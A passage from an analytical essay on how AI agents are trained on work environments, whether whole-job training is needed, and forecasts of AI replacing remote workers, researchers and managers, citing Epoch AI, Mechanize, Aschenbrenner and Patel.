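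One founder told Epoch AI that the companies buying training environments concentrate on work that is both valuable and measurable. Routine office procedures such as filing expense reports suit these environments well, and a typical task costs $200 to $2,000 to create. Interest in longer tasks is growing, and some coding environments now include the tools that programmers use to track and discuss their work. In most of these examples, though, someone else has already decided what the agent should do. Better execution doesn't solve the problem of grading those decisions, and nobody has an equally cheap way to grade a decision such as cancelling a product.

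Mechanize, a start-up that sells training environments to AI companies, eventually wants to make it possible to automate all valuable work, though it concentrates on software engineering for now. The Decoder's *Mechanize is building digital offices to train AI agents* reports that the company wants agents to learn a software developer's whole role, including planning, delegating and correcting mistakes. Mechanize considers existing environments too limited for this because they lack internet access, realistic tools and other agents to work with. Its plans show that at least one company expects whole-job training to be profitable, but they are not evidence that the training works.

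However, customers may not want an agent that behaves like a senior colleague. As ezyang observes, an experienced engineer hired to lead a large project would spend the first weeks reading, asking questions and learning what other teams need. Many users want a coding agent to do what they asked, and would be surprised if it asked about the company's priorities for the next six months. If developers train and sell agents mainly to carry out requests, a model's ability to take on a larger role may go unused.

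### Replacement workers as a by-product

Developers may not need to train AI on whole jobs if it can gain the missing abilities in other ways. Aschenbrenner expected the drop-in worker to come from better general models, once they could learn about the company they worked for, think productively for much longer and use a computer as people do. He thought a small amount of RL might be enough to teach them to plan and correct their own mistakes. His position is close to the general view, because he treats planning as something a capable model can learn with little extra training.

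Models have since overcome much of their trouble using computers and completing long tasks. They still struggle to learn what a particular company wants, and none met Epoch AI's standard for an employee, even when given the background information a new employee would get. Aschenbrenner forecast AI that could do essentially any remote job by 2027, though he warned that progress might stall and leave only expert chatbots. With a year left in the forecast, AI has gone well beyond chatbots but can't yet do most remote jobs from start to finish.

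Patel's forecast of superintelligence by 2030 relies on a less direct route. AI would first match the best human AI researchers, within a couple of years and possibly within months. It would then speed up research so much that it soon equalled the best human experts in every field. The models doing the research wouldn't have to be good at running companies themselves, as long as they could discover how to build models that were.

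This route works only if AI research needs little of the judgement that models lack. TasteVal only partly supports that, because it tested how well models choose experiments after somebody else has chosen the problem. Forecasters disagree widely about the timing. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a November debate hosted by Patel (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo expected superintelligence in 2027, while Ege Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040.

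If training on specific tasks also teaches models to plan, companies will have that ability in the models they already use for execution. They could then give a model a manager's authority by changing its instructions and giving it access to the company's accounts, without an expensive training programme. Drexler predicted that leaders would keep their authority. Whether they did would depend less on the cost of replacing them than on whether owners, customers and the law allowed them to be replaced.
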